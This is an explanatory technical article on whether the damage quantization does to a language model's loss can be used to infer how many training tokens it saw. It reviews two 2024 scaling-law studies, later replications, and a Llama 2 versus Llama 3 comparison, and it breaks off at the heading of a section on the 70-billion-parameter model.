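# Quantization degradation as evidence of how many tokens a language model was trained on

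## What are tokens per parameter and post-training quantization?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Training adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its behavior. Developers often round these numbers after training to save memory, which makes the model's predictions somewhat worse. In 2024 two research groups reported that this damage grows with the amount of text used in training. If this relationship held across models, outsiders could use the damage as evidence of how much text a model was trained on.

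An inspector who has only a model's weights can easily count its parameters, N, because the file lists every weight matrix with its dimensions. The file does not include the number of training tokens, D, and developers do not always publish it. For example, a table of open models in Hugging Face's release note *Welcome Llama 3* has a question mark for the token count of Mixtral 8x22B, whose weights are public. D also cannot be inferred from N. The same table lists 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 70B and 15 trillion for Llama 3 70B, two models of the same size from the same developer.

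### Tokens, loss and compute

A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and a program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before training starts. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens. The number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a token covers an average of 3.94 characters of English in Llama 3 and 3.17 in Llama 2, so the same English text produces 24 percent more tokens with Llama 2's tokenizer. D is the number of tokens processed in pretraining, including repeats when the same text is processed more than once. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning, which turns the pretrained network into a chatbot or a coding assistant,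 comes later.

Cross-entropy loss measures prediction error. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, in units called nats. The model's loss on a test text is the average over all the tokens. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or 13.5 percent, for the correct token. Papers on quantization usually report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of 7.4. When perplexity changes, the change in loss is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new perplexity to the old. For example, a rise in perplexity from 8.34 to 8.68 is a rise in loss of ln(8.68/8.34), or 0.04 nats.

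Training compute, C, follows from N and D by a short argument that Kaplan and colleagues set out. Running one token forward through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to correct each weight, takes about twice as much again. That makes 6N operations per token and, over the whole run,

C ≈ 6ND.

Meta (2024) reported that Llama 3 was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter version, D/N is therefore about 1,900 tokens per parameter, and C is 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

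The formula is approximate. It leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with input length, which by Kaplan's fuller expression would add about 13 percent for Llama 3 8B at its training length of 8,192 tokens. The definition of N also varies. Some parameter counts exclude the embedding table, which holds a vector for each entry in the vocabulary. For Llama 3 8B that table has half a billion parameters, and excluding it raises D/N from 1,875 to about 2,000. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so the N in 6ND is the number of parameters active for one token, not the total. These details matter little for estimating compute to within a factor of two.

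### Why 20 tokens per parameter, and why developers exceed it

A fixed compute budget can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. To find the split that gives the lowest loss, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 205 billion for one with 10 billion. As a test, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as the earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and about one training token per parameter. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly every benchmark.

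Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) rechecked the figure of about 20 tokens per parameter in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They found that the original parameter counts can be interpreted in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2 percent, and that the optimum is near 20 under all three. But the figure was fitted to particular data and a particular architecture. Using its own scaling laws, Meta judged 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 tokens per parameter, to be roughly compute-optimal for its largest Llama 3 model.

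The ratio minimizes loss for a given amount of *training* compute. Running the finished model takes about 2N operations per token, so once a model has processed more than three times as many tokens in use as it did in training, inference has taken more compute than training. A smaller model needs less compute for each of those tokens. Meta estimated the Chinchilla-optimal amount for an 8-billion-parameter model at about 200 billion tokens but trained on 15 trillion because performance kept improving. A larger model could have matched the result with less training compute, but would have needed more compute to run. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) calls such models overtrained, which means only that their ratio is far above 20, not that they have overfitted by memorizing their training text at the expense of performance on new text.

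Overtraining is now normal for open models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, reported in *Open-weight models* (August 2025) that the ratio of tokens to active parameters had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models stood at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. But the ratio varies widely between models. For two models released in June 2024, Epoch AI lists 26 tokens per parameter for Nemotron-4 340B and 96 for Qwen2-72B. The incentive to overtrain may also be getting stronger. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that if users draw many answers from a model and need only one to be right, the best ratio for a combined training and inference budget is far above 20 tokens per parameter.

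An inspector therefore can't rely on parameter count alone to estimate a model's training tokens or compute. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 160 billion tokens and 7.7 × 10²¹ operations for Llama 3 8B, both too low by a factor of 94. Training Llama 3 8B took slightly more compute than training Chinchilla, which has nearly nine times as many parameters.

### Rounding four weights to 3 bits

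Weights are normally 16-bit numbers after training. Post-training quantization rounds them to fewer bits without any retraining. Quantization-aware training instead uses rounded weights during training, so the network learns to tolerate them. The bit width, P, is the number of bits per stored weight. Each weight can take 2ᴾ different values, which is eight at 3 bits. Llama 3 8B takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 3 gigabytes at 3 bits. The 3-bit version also generates text faster, since the bottleneck is usually moving weights from memory to the processor.

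The simplest method stores a small integer for each weight and one scale for a whole block of weights. *The Uniqueness of LLaMA3-70B Series with Per-Channel Quantization* (Qin, 2024) gives a common formula for the scale, which is the largest absolute weight in the block divided by 2ᴾ⁻¹ − 1, where P is the number of bits. At 3 bits, the divisor is 3. The method divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest integer, and stores that integer. Multiplying the integer by the scale gives the weight that the quantized model uses. At 3 bits, the block 0.09, −0.04, 0.02, −0.07 has a scale of 0.03. If the first weight were 0.90 instead, the scale would be 0.30.

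| Original weight | Stored integer | Restored weight | Original, with outlier | Stored integer | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.90 |
| −0.04 | −1 | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.07 | −2 | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0 | 0 |

In the first block, three of the weights are off by 0.01. In the second, the large weight is stored exactly, but anything smaller than 0.15 now rounds to zero, including the other three weights. A weight large enough to have this effect on the rest of its block is called an outlier weight.

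The number of weights that share a scale therefore matters a good deal. Per-channel quantization uses one scale for an entire row of a weight matrix, which has thousands of weights in a large model. Per-group quantization splits the row into groups, typically of 128 weights, so an outlier can reduce the precision of at most 127 others. The extra scales add about 0.15 bits of storage per weight for groups of 128, according to *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022).

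### Round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ

A quantizer is the rounding procedure together with its settings. The table above uses round-to-nearest, which rounds each weight separately and requires only the weights.

GPTQ is designed to preserve each layer's output rather than the individual weights. It runs a small sample of text through the model (Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens) to record each layer's inputs. Then it rounds the weights in each row one after another, adjusting the remaining weights after each rounding to offset the error in the layer's output. For instance, if two inputs tend to rise and fall together and rounding raises the first weight by 0.01, lowering the second by 0.01 before rounding it cancels most of the error.

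Activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ) protects the small share of weights that matter far more than the rest because they multiply large inputs. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) scale these weights up before rounding and scale their inputs down to match, which leaves the product unchanged but reduces the effect of rounding error on the important weights. Scaling them up too much makes rounding coarser for the other weights. On a model with 6.7 billion parameters, doubling the most important 1 percent of channels lowered perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92, while multiplying them by four lowered it only to 12.36. AWQ therefore searches for the best compromise in each layer.

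Both papers tested that same model, OPT-6.7B, at 3 bits on a standard corpus of Wikipedia articles. Before quantization its perplexity was 10.86.

| Quantizer at 3 bits | Scale shared by | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | whole row | about 5,800 | 6.3 | Frantar and colleagues |
| Round-to-nearest | group of 128 | 23.54 | 0.77 | Lin and colleagues |
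| GPTQ | whole row | 14.86 | 0.31 | Frantar and colleagues |
| AWQ | group of 128 | 11.39 | 0.05 | Lin and colleagues |

The quantization degradation is the rise in loss. Here it varies more than a hundredfold for one model at one bit width, so a degradation figure can't be interpreted without knowing the quantizer, and an inspector could compare a measurement only with others made in the same way. Even "round-to-nearest" covers slightly different procedures. At 3 bits, Lin and colleagues divide the largest weight by 4, Qin divides it by 3, and Frantar and colleagues spread the eight values between the smallest and largest weights in the row. These three conventions give steps of 0.0225, 0.030 and 0.023 for the first block of four weights above.

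Papers also differ in how they report the increase in loss after quantization. Kumar and colleagues use the absolute difference in nats, whereas *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) divides that difference by the original loss. An increase from 2.12 to 2.16 nats is 0.04 nats on the first measure and 1.9 percent on the second.

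### Learning-rate schedules

At each training step, an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the model's weights slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. It rises to its peak during a short warmup and later has to come down, usually to a small fraction of the peak or to zero. This learning-rate decay produces a marked drop in loss. Two learning-rate schedules are common.

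Cosine decay starts lowering the rate as soon as the warmup ends, along half a cosine wave. If t is the number of steps since the warmup and T the number planned, then

rate = floor + ½ (peak − floor) (1 + cos(πt/T)).

The floor is often 10 percent of the peak, which puts the rate at 55 percent of the peak halfway through the run and at 12 percent with a tenth of the run left. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss is lowest when T matches the actual length of training, so a developer has to choose D in advance. A checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved during training, also differs from a finished model trained on the same number of tokens. Halfway through a cosine run the rate is still high, whereas a run planned for half the length would have completed its decay by then.

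Warmup-stable-decay holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final phase. In experiments with a 210-million-parameter model, *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) showed that a linear decay to zero over the last 20 percent of steps matches a well-tuned cosine schedule. Because nothing before the decay depends on when the run will end, a developer can save checkpoints during the constant phase and run a short decay from each, producing several finished models with different token counts from one long run. The original Llama models used cosine decay, while newer open models such as SmolLM3 and Apertus use warmup-stable-decay.

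### From degradation to compute

The inference has three steps. First, the inspector quantizes the weights with a specified quantizer, measures the rise in loss on a fixed text, and reads the corresponding tokens per parameter from a curve fitted to models with known token counts. Second, multiplying by the parameter count N gives the token count D. Third, 6ND gives the training compute. For a model with 8 billion parameters, an estimate of 1,900 tokens per parameter gives about 15 trillion tokens and 7.2 × 10²³ operations; an estimate of 950 would halve both. Any error in the first step therefore carries through to both results, while the other two steps add little error because they only multiply by known numbers. The accuracy of the estimates depends almost entirely on whether degradation tracks D/N in the same way across models trained with different optimizers, schedules, data and other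 settings. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that it does not, and that much of the rise in loss comes from the decay of the learning rate.

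## Does quantization degradation grow with training tokens?

Two studies from November 2024 found that quantization degradation grows with training tokens, and each expressed the finding as a formula. Kumar and colleagues trained their own small models, each to a chosen token count. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues quantized saved checkpoints of existing models in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2025; preprint 2024). The two formulas agree closely on the effect of tokens, but less well on the effects of model size and bit width.

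### Small models trained from scratch

Kumar and colleagues trained 465 models. Their main sweep combined four sizes (30, 60, 110 and 220 million parameters, excluding embeddings) with five token counts (1.5, 3, 6, 13 and 26 billion). They trained each combination more than 20 times at different numerical precisions, because most of the paper concerns training in low precision. The formula for post-training quantization uses only the models trained at 16 bits, so it is based on at most 20 combinations of size and token count, each quantized to several bit widths. The number of tokens per parameter (D/N) in these runs ranges from 7, for the largest model on the fewest tokens, to about 870, for the smallest model on the most.

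The models shared one architecture, one training corpus and a cosine learning-rate schedule. Kumar and colleagues quantized them with GPTQ and measured the rise in loss on held-out web text. At every model size, the degradation grew with the number of training tokens. At a fixed token count, larger models degraded less. The formula they fitted is

δ = C_T × (D^γD / N^γN) × e^(−P/γ)

where δ is the degradation in nats and P the bit width after quantization. Apart from D and N, the other symbols are fitted constants: γD = 0.507, γN = 0.344, γ = 0.591 and C_T = 0.0598.

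The factor D^0.507 is close to the square root of D. Doubling the training tokens multiplies the degradation by 1.42, and increasing them tenfold multiplies it by 3.2.

At a fixed token count, degradation is proportional to 1/N^0.344, so a model with ten times as many parameters has 45 percent of the degradation.

The last factor, e^(−P/0.591), gives the effect of the bit width, P. Removing one bit roughly doubles the gap between neighboring values a weight can take, and under this formula it multiplies the degradation by 5.4, as much as training on 28 times as many tokens would. Small differences in how coarsely a quantizer rounds can therefore outweigh large differences in D.

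C_T sets the overall scale. Kumar and colleagues also included a constant inside the exponential when fitting, but omitted it from the published formula for readability. The formula is therefore more reliable for ratios, such as those above, than for absolute values in nats.

The fit has an R² of 0.97, meaning that the formula accounts for 97 percent of the variation in degradation among the measured points. This is weaker evidence about tokens than it seems, partly because Kumar and colleagues computed it on the same points they used to fit the constants, so it does not measure how well the formula predicts a new model. Each bit also changes the degradation more than fivefold, so bit width probably accounts for a large part of the variation. A formula could capture the effect of bit width and still be inaccurate about the effect of D. The paper also tests predictions on models with up to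 1.7 billion parameters, but those runs concern training in low precision.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with AWQ and with round-to-nearest. The same form of equation fitted both, with somewhat different constants. Because a crude method and two sophisticated ones behaved alike, they argued that any new post-training quantization method should also do worse on models trained on more data. They also tested a linear learning-rate decay instead of the cosine schedule, but only on the 30-million-parameter model.

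They wrote that their fitted constants "are unlikely to be useful" to others, because such constants depend heavily on architecture and data. Their claims were about the trend and the form of the equation. They also noted that they had used a single architecture and measured only loss, not performance on tasks. Their experiments were far from current models too, stopping just short of 1,000 tokens per parameter, while the paper discusses predictions up to 100,000. An inspector could use the shape of this curve as a hypothesis, but would have to refit the constants on models similar to the one being inspected.

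### When more training makes the quantized model worse

If degradation keeps growing with D, more training can eventually harm a model that its developer plans to quantize. Extra tokens have two opposite effects on the quantized model's loss. They improve the original model, but by less and less: in the standard scaling law, the part of the loss that depends on data is B/D^β, which flattens out as D grows. They also add degradation, which keeps rising at roughly the rate of a square root. Early in training the improvement is larger. The critical data size is the point at which one more token adds as much degradation as it removes from the original loss. Setting the two rates equal gives

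D_crit = [β B N^γN e^(P/γ) / (γD C_T)]^(1/(γD + β)).

Kumar and colleagues fitted β at 0.497, so γD + β is almost exactly 1 and the outer exponent hardly matters. The critical data size is then nearly proportional to N^0.34 and to e^(P/0.59). Adding one bit multiplies it by 5.4. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies it by only 2.2, so the critical number of tokens *per parameter* falls as models grow.

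The problem is confined to low bit widths because the critical data size grows exponentially with bit width. Going from 3 bits to 8 multiplies it by about 4,600, and Kumar and colleagues concluded that reaching it at 8 bits would take an unreasonable amount of data. For models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, they expected the effect to become noticeable at around 5 bits and to dominate below that. In their sweep, the loss after quantization rose with further training only when the number of tokens per parameter was very high.

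The formulas in the second study also imply a turning point, although Ouyang and colleagues did not derive one. They fitted one formula to the degradation of the Pythia models and another to the loss before quantization. Together, the formulas give a best token count for a 1-billion-parameter model of about 60 billion if GPTQ will round it to 3 bits, and about 175 billion for 4 bits. Developers now train models of that size on trillions of tokens.

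The quantized model's loss falls until the turning point and then rises as D grows, so two different token counts can give the same loss. An inspector should therefore measure the degradation, which only rises with D and so could identify a single value of D.

### Checkpoints of the Pythia models

Ouyang and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models released with checkpoints from throughout training. They took 20 checkpoints from each of six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, with the last checkpoint at about 206 billion tokens. Pythia's training continued to 300 billion tokens, but they left out later checkpoints because by then the models were seeing the same text for a second time. D/N in this data ranges from less than 0.1 to about 1,300.

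They quantized the checkpoints with GPTQ to 2, 3 and 4 bits and measured the rise in loss on 1,000 web texts. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the results were almost identical on text from Wikipedia. At 3 bits, that model showed little degradation until about 100 billion training tokens, whereas the 160-million and 1-billion-parameter models degraded much earlier and more severely.

The paper uses more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints, most of which come from quantizing the same models in several ways. The Pythia results come from 120 checkpoints of six training runs that followed the same recipe. Successive checkpoints of one run are not independent. They were also all saved before the run had finished lowering its learning rate, which is why Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues object to intermediate checkpoints.

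Ouyang and colleagues first fitted each factor separately and then all three together, with nearly the same exponents. The joint formula is

Δ = 0.017 × D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967).

Here N again excludes embeddings. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and rounded to 4 bits, the formula gives 0.046 nats.

They then repeated the 4-bit measurements with AWQ and with bitsandbytes, a widely used quantization library, and fitted a new formula for each quantizer. The exponent on P is meaningless in these fits because every point has the same bit width. The last two columns below show the formulas' results for two hypothetical models, both with 100 tokens per parameter.

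| Quantizer at 4 bits | Exponent on D | Exponent on N | 1B parameters, 100B tokens (nats) | 10B parameters, 1T tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 0.655 | 0.384 | 0.034 | 0.064 |
| AWQ | 0.595 | 0.399 | 0.028 | 0.043 |
| bitsandbytes | 0.574 | 0.284 | 0.075 | 0.146 |

Degradation rises with training tokens under all three quantizers. Ouyang and colleagues call the trends nearly identical and the differences between the formulas slight. That is fair for establishing a trend but less so for estimating the number of training tokens, D, because for the smaller model the bitsandbytes formula gives more than twice the degradation of the GPTQ formula.

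The GPTQ row also differs from the joint formula, even though both describe GPTQ on the same Pythia checkpoints. The exponent on D is 0.655 in the fit to 4-bit results alone and 0.525 in the joint fit to all bit widths, so a thousandfold increase in tokens multiplies the predicted degradation by 92 in the 4-bit fit and by 38 in the joint fit. For the smaller model, the 4-bit fit predicts a degradation of 0.046 nats and the joint fit predicts 0.034. The 2-bit results, which reach several nats, may dominate the joint fit and make it less accurate for the much smaller 4-bit values.

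To test whether the formula holds beyond Pythia, Ouyang and colleagues fitted it to three other groups of models, with new constants for each. All the models in the first group, the Spectra research suite, were trained on 300 billion tokens, so that fit can test the effects of size and bit width but not of token count. The other two groups, the Llama and Qwen families, do vary in token count. The fitted formula matched the measured degradation in these families well enough for Ouyang and colleagues to call their laws broadly applicable, but they compared its predictions with the same families they had used to fit the constants. A harder test would fit the constants on some families and predict the degradation of another, as an inspector would have to do.

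Ouyang and colleagues also suggested using the relationship in reverse, with degradation as a signal of how fully a model is trained. A value near zero after low-bit quantization would suggest an undertrained model. They calculated that reaching a degradation of 0.2 nats at 4 bits, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 18 percent, would take 4.5 trillion training tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters, 17 trillion for one with 70 billion and 48 trillion for one with 405 billion. These values appear to follow the 4-bit fit. The joint formula would give about 10 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model instead of 17 trillion.

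They listed several limits. Their Pythia data stops at a few hundred billion tokens, far fewer than developers now use. It covers models with a single stage of pretraining, whereas developers now add stages with different data and then fine-tune the model, which may change how it responds to quantization. They did not study mixture-of-experts models. They also found that linear, exponential and logarithmic formulas might fit the data reasonably well. The choice of formula matters most when extrapolating far beyond the data, because formulas that agree up to 200 billion tokens can differ widely at 15 trillion.

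### Comparing the two laws

The table shows how much each formula changes the predicted degradation when one or two of its inputs change.

| Change | Kumar and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the tokens | × 1.42 | × 1.44 |
| Ten times the tokens | × 3.2 | × 3.4 |
| Ten times the parameters, same tokens | × 0.45 | × 0.59 |
| Ten times the parameters and the tokens | × 1.5 | × 2.0 |
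| 4 bits reduced to 3 | × 5.4 | × 4.9 |
| 8 bits reduced to 4 | × 870 | × 45 |

The two studies agree closely on tokens, even though one used finished models with at most 220 million parameters, the other used unfinished models with up to 12 billion, and their training data differed. Both found that degradation grows roughly with the square root of D, the number of training tokens. Some of this agreement may be luck, since Ouyang and colleagues' exponent ranges from 0.525 to 0.655 depending on the quantizer and the bit widths included. Still, degradation grows more slowly than the token count in every version.

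Kumar and colleagues model bit width with an exponential, in which each bit removed has the same proportional effect, while Ouyang and colleagues use a power law, in which this effect grows as fewer bits remain. The two formulas are close between 3 and 4 bits, where both groups had data, but they differ by a factor of almost 20 on the step from 8 bits to 4. An inspector can avoid this disagreement by always measuring at the same bit width.

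Model size affects degradation even among models trained on the same number of tokens per parameter (D/N). Kumar and colleagues described degradation as approximately a power law in D/N because they considered the exponents on D and N similar, but the exponents differ in both their formula and that of Ouyang and colleagues. At the same D/N, a model ten times larger degrades about 1.5 times as much according to Kumar and colleagues and 2 times as much according to Ouyang and colleagues.

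Within the sevenfold range of model sizes that Kumar and colleagues trained, the difference is at most a factor of 1.4, but it grows as the gap in size widens. Between a 220-million-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model at equal D/N, the first formula predicts a 2.6-fold difference in degradation and the second predicts a 5.6-fold difference.

No single curve of degradation against tokens per parameter can therefore serve for models of every size. The inspector knows N and can still estimate the token count by including N in the formula, but this requires the right exponent on N, and the studies disagree about that exponent. Suppose that a 1-billion-parameter model and a 10-billion-parameter model show the same degradation. The first formula implies that the larger model was trained on 4.8 times as many tokens as the smaller one, while the second implies 2.7 times as many. If an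 inspector calibrated on small models and then measured a large one, the estimate would depend on which exponent they used.

### Later tests and competing formulas

The most direct replication is by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, who trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on a different corpus. With a cosine schedule, as in Kumar and colleagues' work, degradation again rose noticeably with the token count. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, it rose more slowly in the smaller model and did not rise in the larger one. The original observation therefore holds with a cosine schedule, but its cause is disputed.

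A related effect appears in models trained with rounding from the start. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) reports that the loss gap caused by 4-bit weights and activations widens with more training tokens and narrows as model size grows, as in the two 2024 studies. The paper tests how well its fitted law, which includes both factors, extrapolates, using models of up to 973 million parameters and 200 billion training tokens.

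Other researchers have modeled degradation from post-training quantization without a term for training tokens. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) predicts benchmark accuracy from model size, bit width, the number of weights sharing a scale, and the size of the text sample the quantizer uses. The fit has an adjusted R² of 0.95, and a fit using only model size and bit width reaches 0.91. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares several scaling laws, including another post-training law without a token term, published by Cao and colleagues in 2024.

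Degradation may still grow with D even if a formula without D fits well. The fitted models may have similar token counts, or the effect of D may be small compared with that of using one fewer bit. But if model size and quantizer settings explain most of the differences between quantized models, D has to be estimated from the small remainder, which every other difference in training recipe also affects.

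*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 76 quantized configurations from five model families and found that, at the same bit width, some kept most of their benchmark performance while others lost much of it, depending on model size, quantizer and task. The number format also affects how well the scaling laws fit. Kumar and colleagues fitted their laws to integer rounding, and *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) reports that a follow-up study by Sun and colleagues found that the Kumar law fits floating-point formats poorly.

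In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the least encouraging result for an inspector. They took Pythia checkpoints, in which size and training stage vary independently, quantized them by rounding weights to the nearest value, and measured the rise in loss on worked answers in mathematics, coding and question answering. They fitted one set of predictors that used a model's size, token count and original loss. A simpler predictor used only the median degradation of other models at the same quantizer settings. They fixed the predictions before making the test measurements.

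For new models, the median generally predicted degradation as well as the fit did, or better. It was more accurate, for example, on Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which were larger than any in the fit. Knowing the token count did not help predict an unfamiliar model's degradation, and if that is generally true, the token count cannot be inferred from the degradation. The evidence is limited, since the fit for whole-row quantization used only three model sizes at three training stages, and a regression with so few points extrapolates badly. Even so, the tested models came from the same family as those in the fit and shared their training recipe, which made the test easier than the cases an inspector would normally face.

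Cheng and colleagues also found that the effect of bit width looks more like a threshold than a smooth curve. With one scale per row, the loss increase was large at 3 bits and small at 4 bits or more. The threshold shifted with the number of weights sharing a scale, which neither of the 2024 formulas includes.

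## Did Llama 3 lose more under quantization because it was trained on more tokens?

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, seven months before the two scaling-law studies appeared. Users soon noticed that quantization degraded the 8-billion-parameter model more than it had degraded Llama 2 7B. Meta had trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so the extra training was an obvious possible cause. Measurements confirm that Llama 3 8B lost more at 3 and 4 bits, but they don't establish that the extra tokens were responsible. Meta changed much else between the two generations, and models trained on the same number of tokens also differ widely in how much they lose.

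### Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *How Good Are Low-bit Quantized LLAMA3 Models?*, quantized Llama 3 8B and 70B with eight post-training methods, at widths from 1 to 8 bits. For GPTQ and AWQ, they used 128 passages from WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as sample text. They also measured perplexity on WikiText2. A later version of the paper added figures for Llama 2 7B. In the table, each group of 128 weights shares one scale.

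| Quantizer | Bits | Llama 3 8B, perplexity | Llama 2 7B, perplexity | Llama 3 8B, rise in loss (nats) | Llama 2 7B, rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6.1 | 5.5 | – | – |
| Round-to-nearest | 4 | 8.5 | 5.7 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| AWQ | 4 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Round-to-nearest | 3 | 27.9 | 6.7 | 1.52 | 0.20 |
| GPTQ | 3 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
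| AWQ | 3 | 8.2 | 6.2 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Round-to-nearest | 2 | 1,900 | 4,200 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| GPTQ | 2 | 210 | 60.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| AWQ | 2 | 1,700,000 | 220,000 | 12.5 | 10.6 |

At 8 bits Llama 3 8B lost almost nothing with any of these quantizers. At 2 bits both models broke down. The AWQ version of Llama 3 did worse than a model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Results at 2 bits also reproduce poorly. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization in LLMs* (2025) reports a perplexity of 36.8 for Llama 2 7B with GPTQ at 2 bits, which is half a nat lower in log perplexity than the figure from Huang and colleagues, although the two papers nearly agree at 3 bits.

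The 4-bit figures are imprecise because Huang and colleagues give perplexities to only one decimal place. The 0.02 nats for Llama 2 with AWQ could be anything from zero to 0.04.

That leaves 3 bits as the clearest comparison. Llama 3 8B lost 2.2 times as much as Llama 2 7B with GPTQ, 2.5 times as much with AWQ and 7.7 times as much with round-to-nearest. On C4, a collection of web pages, the ratios were 3.3, 2.1 and about 14, respectively. For models with these sizes and token counts, both scaling laws predict a ratio of about 2.7. The GPTQ and AWQ ratios are fairly close to that, but the round-to-nearest ratios are far higher, even though Kumar and colleagues had found that the same form of law fitted all three quantizers.

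*Perplexity*, a documentation page for the open-source program llama.cpp, compares the same two models using the quantizers built into llama.cpp, which runs language models. At about 5 bits per weight, the loss rose by 0.014 nats for Llama 2 7B and 0.028 for Llama 3 8B. At about 3 bits, it rose by 0.10 and 0.45. At 8 bits, both increases were below 0.001 nats, and Llama 3's was slightly smaller. Llama 3 therefore did lose more at 3 and 5 bits, but the size of the difference depends on the bit width as well as the quantizer.

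The documentation also warns against comparing perplexities between models with different tokenizers. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review* that Meta enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 128,000. By Meta's figures, each Llama 3 token therefore covers about 24 percent more text, so a rise of 0.30 nats per token is a smaller rise per character than it would be in Llama 2. Measured per character, the 3-bit ratios fall from 2.2 to about 1.8 for GPTQ and from 2.5 to about 2.0 for AWQ. Llama 3 still loses more, but part of the apparent difference comes from measuring per token.

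### How the token count became the explanation

Huang and colleagues did not vary the number of training tokens, and they brought up Llama 3's long pretraining to explain a different result. Fine-tuning a 4-bit model on a small set of instructions to repair the damage had worked for the earlier Llama models, but it made Llama 3 worse. Their "intuitive analysis" was that a tiny dataset cannot make up for what quantization removes from a model with such extensive pretraining.

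Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) suggested in *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* that more thorough pretraining leaves a model with fewer redundant representations, which makes it more sensitive to rounding. In 2024, some users similarly thought that Llama 3 made fuller use of the precision of its weights than earlier models did, according to *Quantizing Llama 3 8B seems more harmful*, a note on an online discussion.

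One user in that discussion guessed instead that Llama 3 loses more when rounded because Meta trained it in BF16, a 16-bit format with a wider range but less precision than the more common FP16. The llama.cpp measurements are evidence against this. Converting Llama 3 8B from BF16 to FP16 changed its loss by only 0.0004 nats, and rounding it to 8 bits changed it about as little. If the original format were the problem, these conversions should already have caused some visible damage.

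Outlier weights are a stronger alternative to the token explanation. *ClusComp* (2025) reports that most layers of Llama 3 contain more outliers than those of earlier Llama models. This could explain both why Llama 3 loses more under quantization and why round-to-nearest, which doesn't compensate for rounding errors, hurts it so much more than GPTQ or AWQ does. Longer training may have produced the outliers, but a change in the optimizer settings or the data could have too, and comparing Llama 2 with Llama 3 can't separate these causes.

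The first two Llama generations make a cleaner comparison because they share a vocabulary and are almost the same size. Meta trained the original 7-billion-parameter Llama on 1 trillion tokens, half as many as Llama 2 7B. Under the scaling laws, Llama 2 should lose about 1.4 times as much. In Huang and colleagues' 3-bit measurements on WikiText2, the original Llama lost 0.21 nats with round-to-nearest, 0.15 with GPTQ and 0.13 with AWQ, while Llama 2 lost 0.20, 0.14 and 0.12. These differences are within rounding error, so doubling the tokens had no measurable effect. This is only one pair of models, and their training recipes differed in ways that could have hidden an effect, but the comparison between Llama 2 and Llama 3 has the same problem.

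### The 70-billion-parameter model

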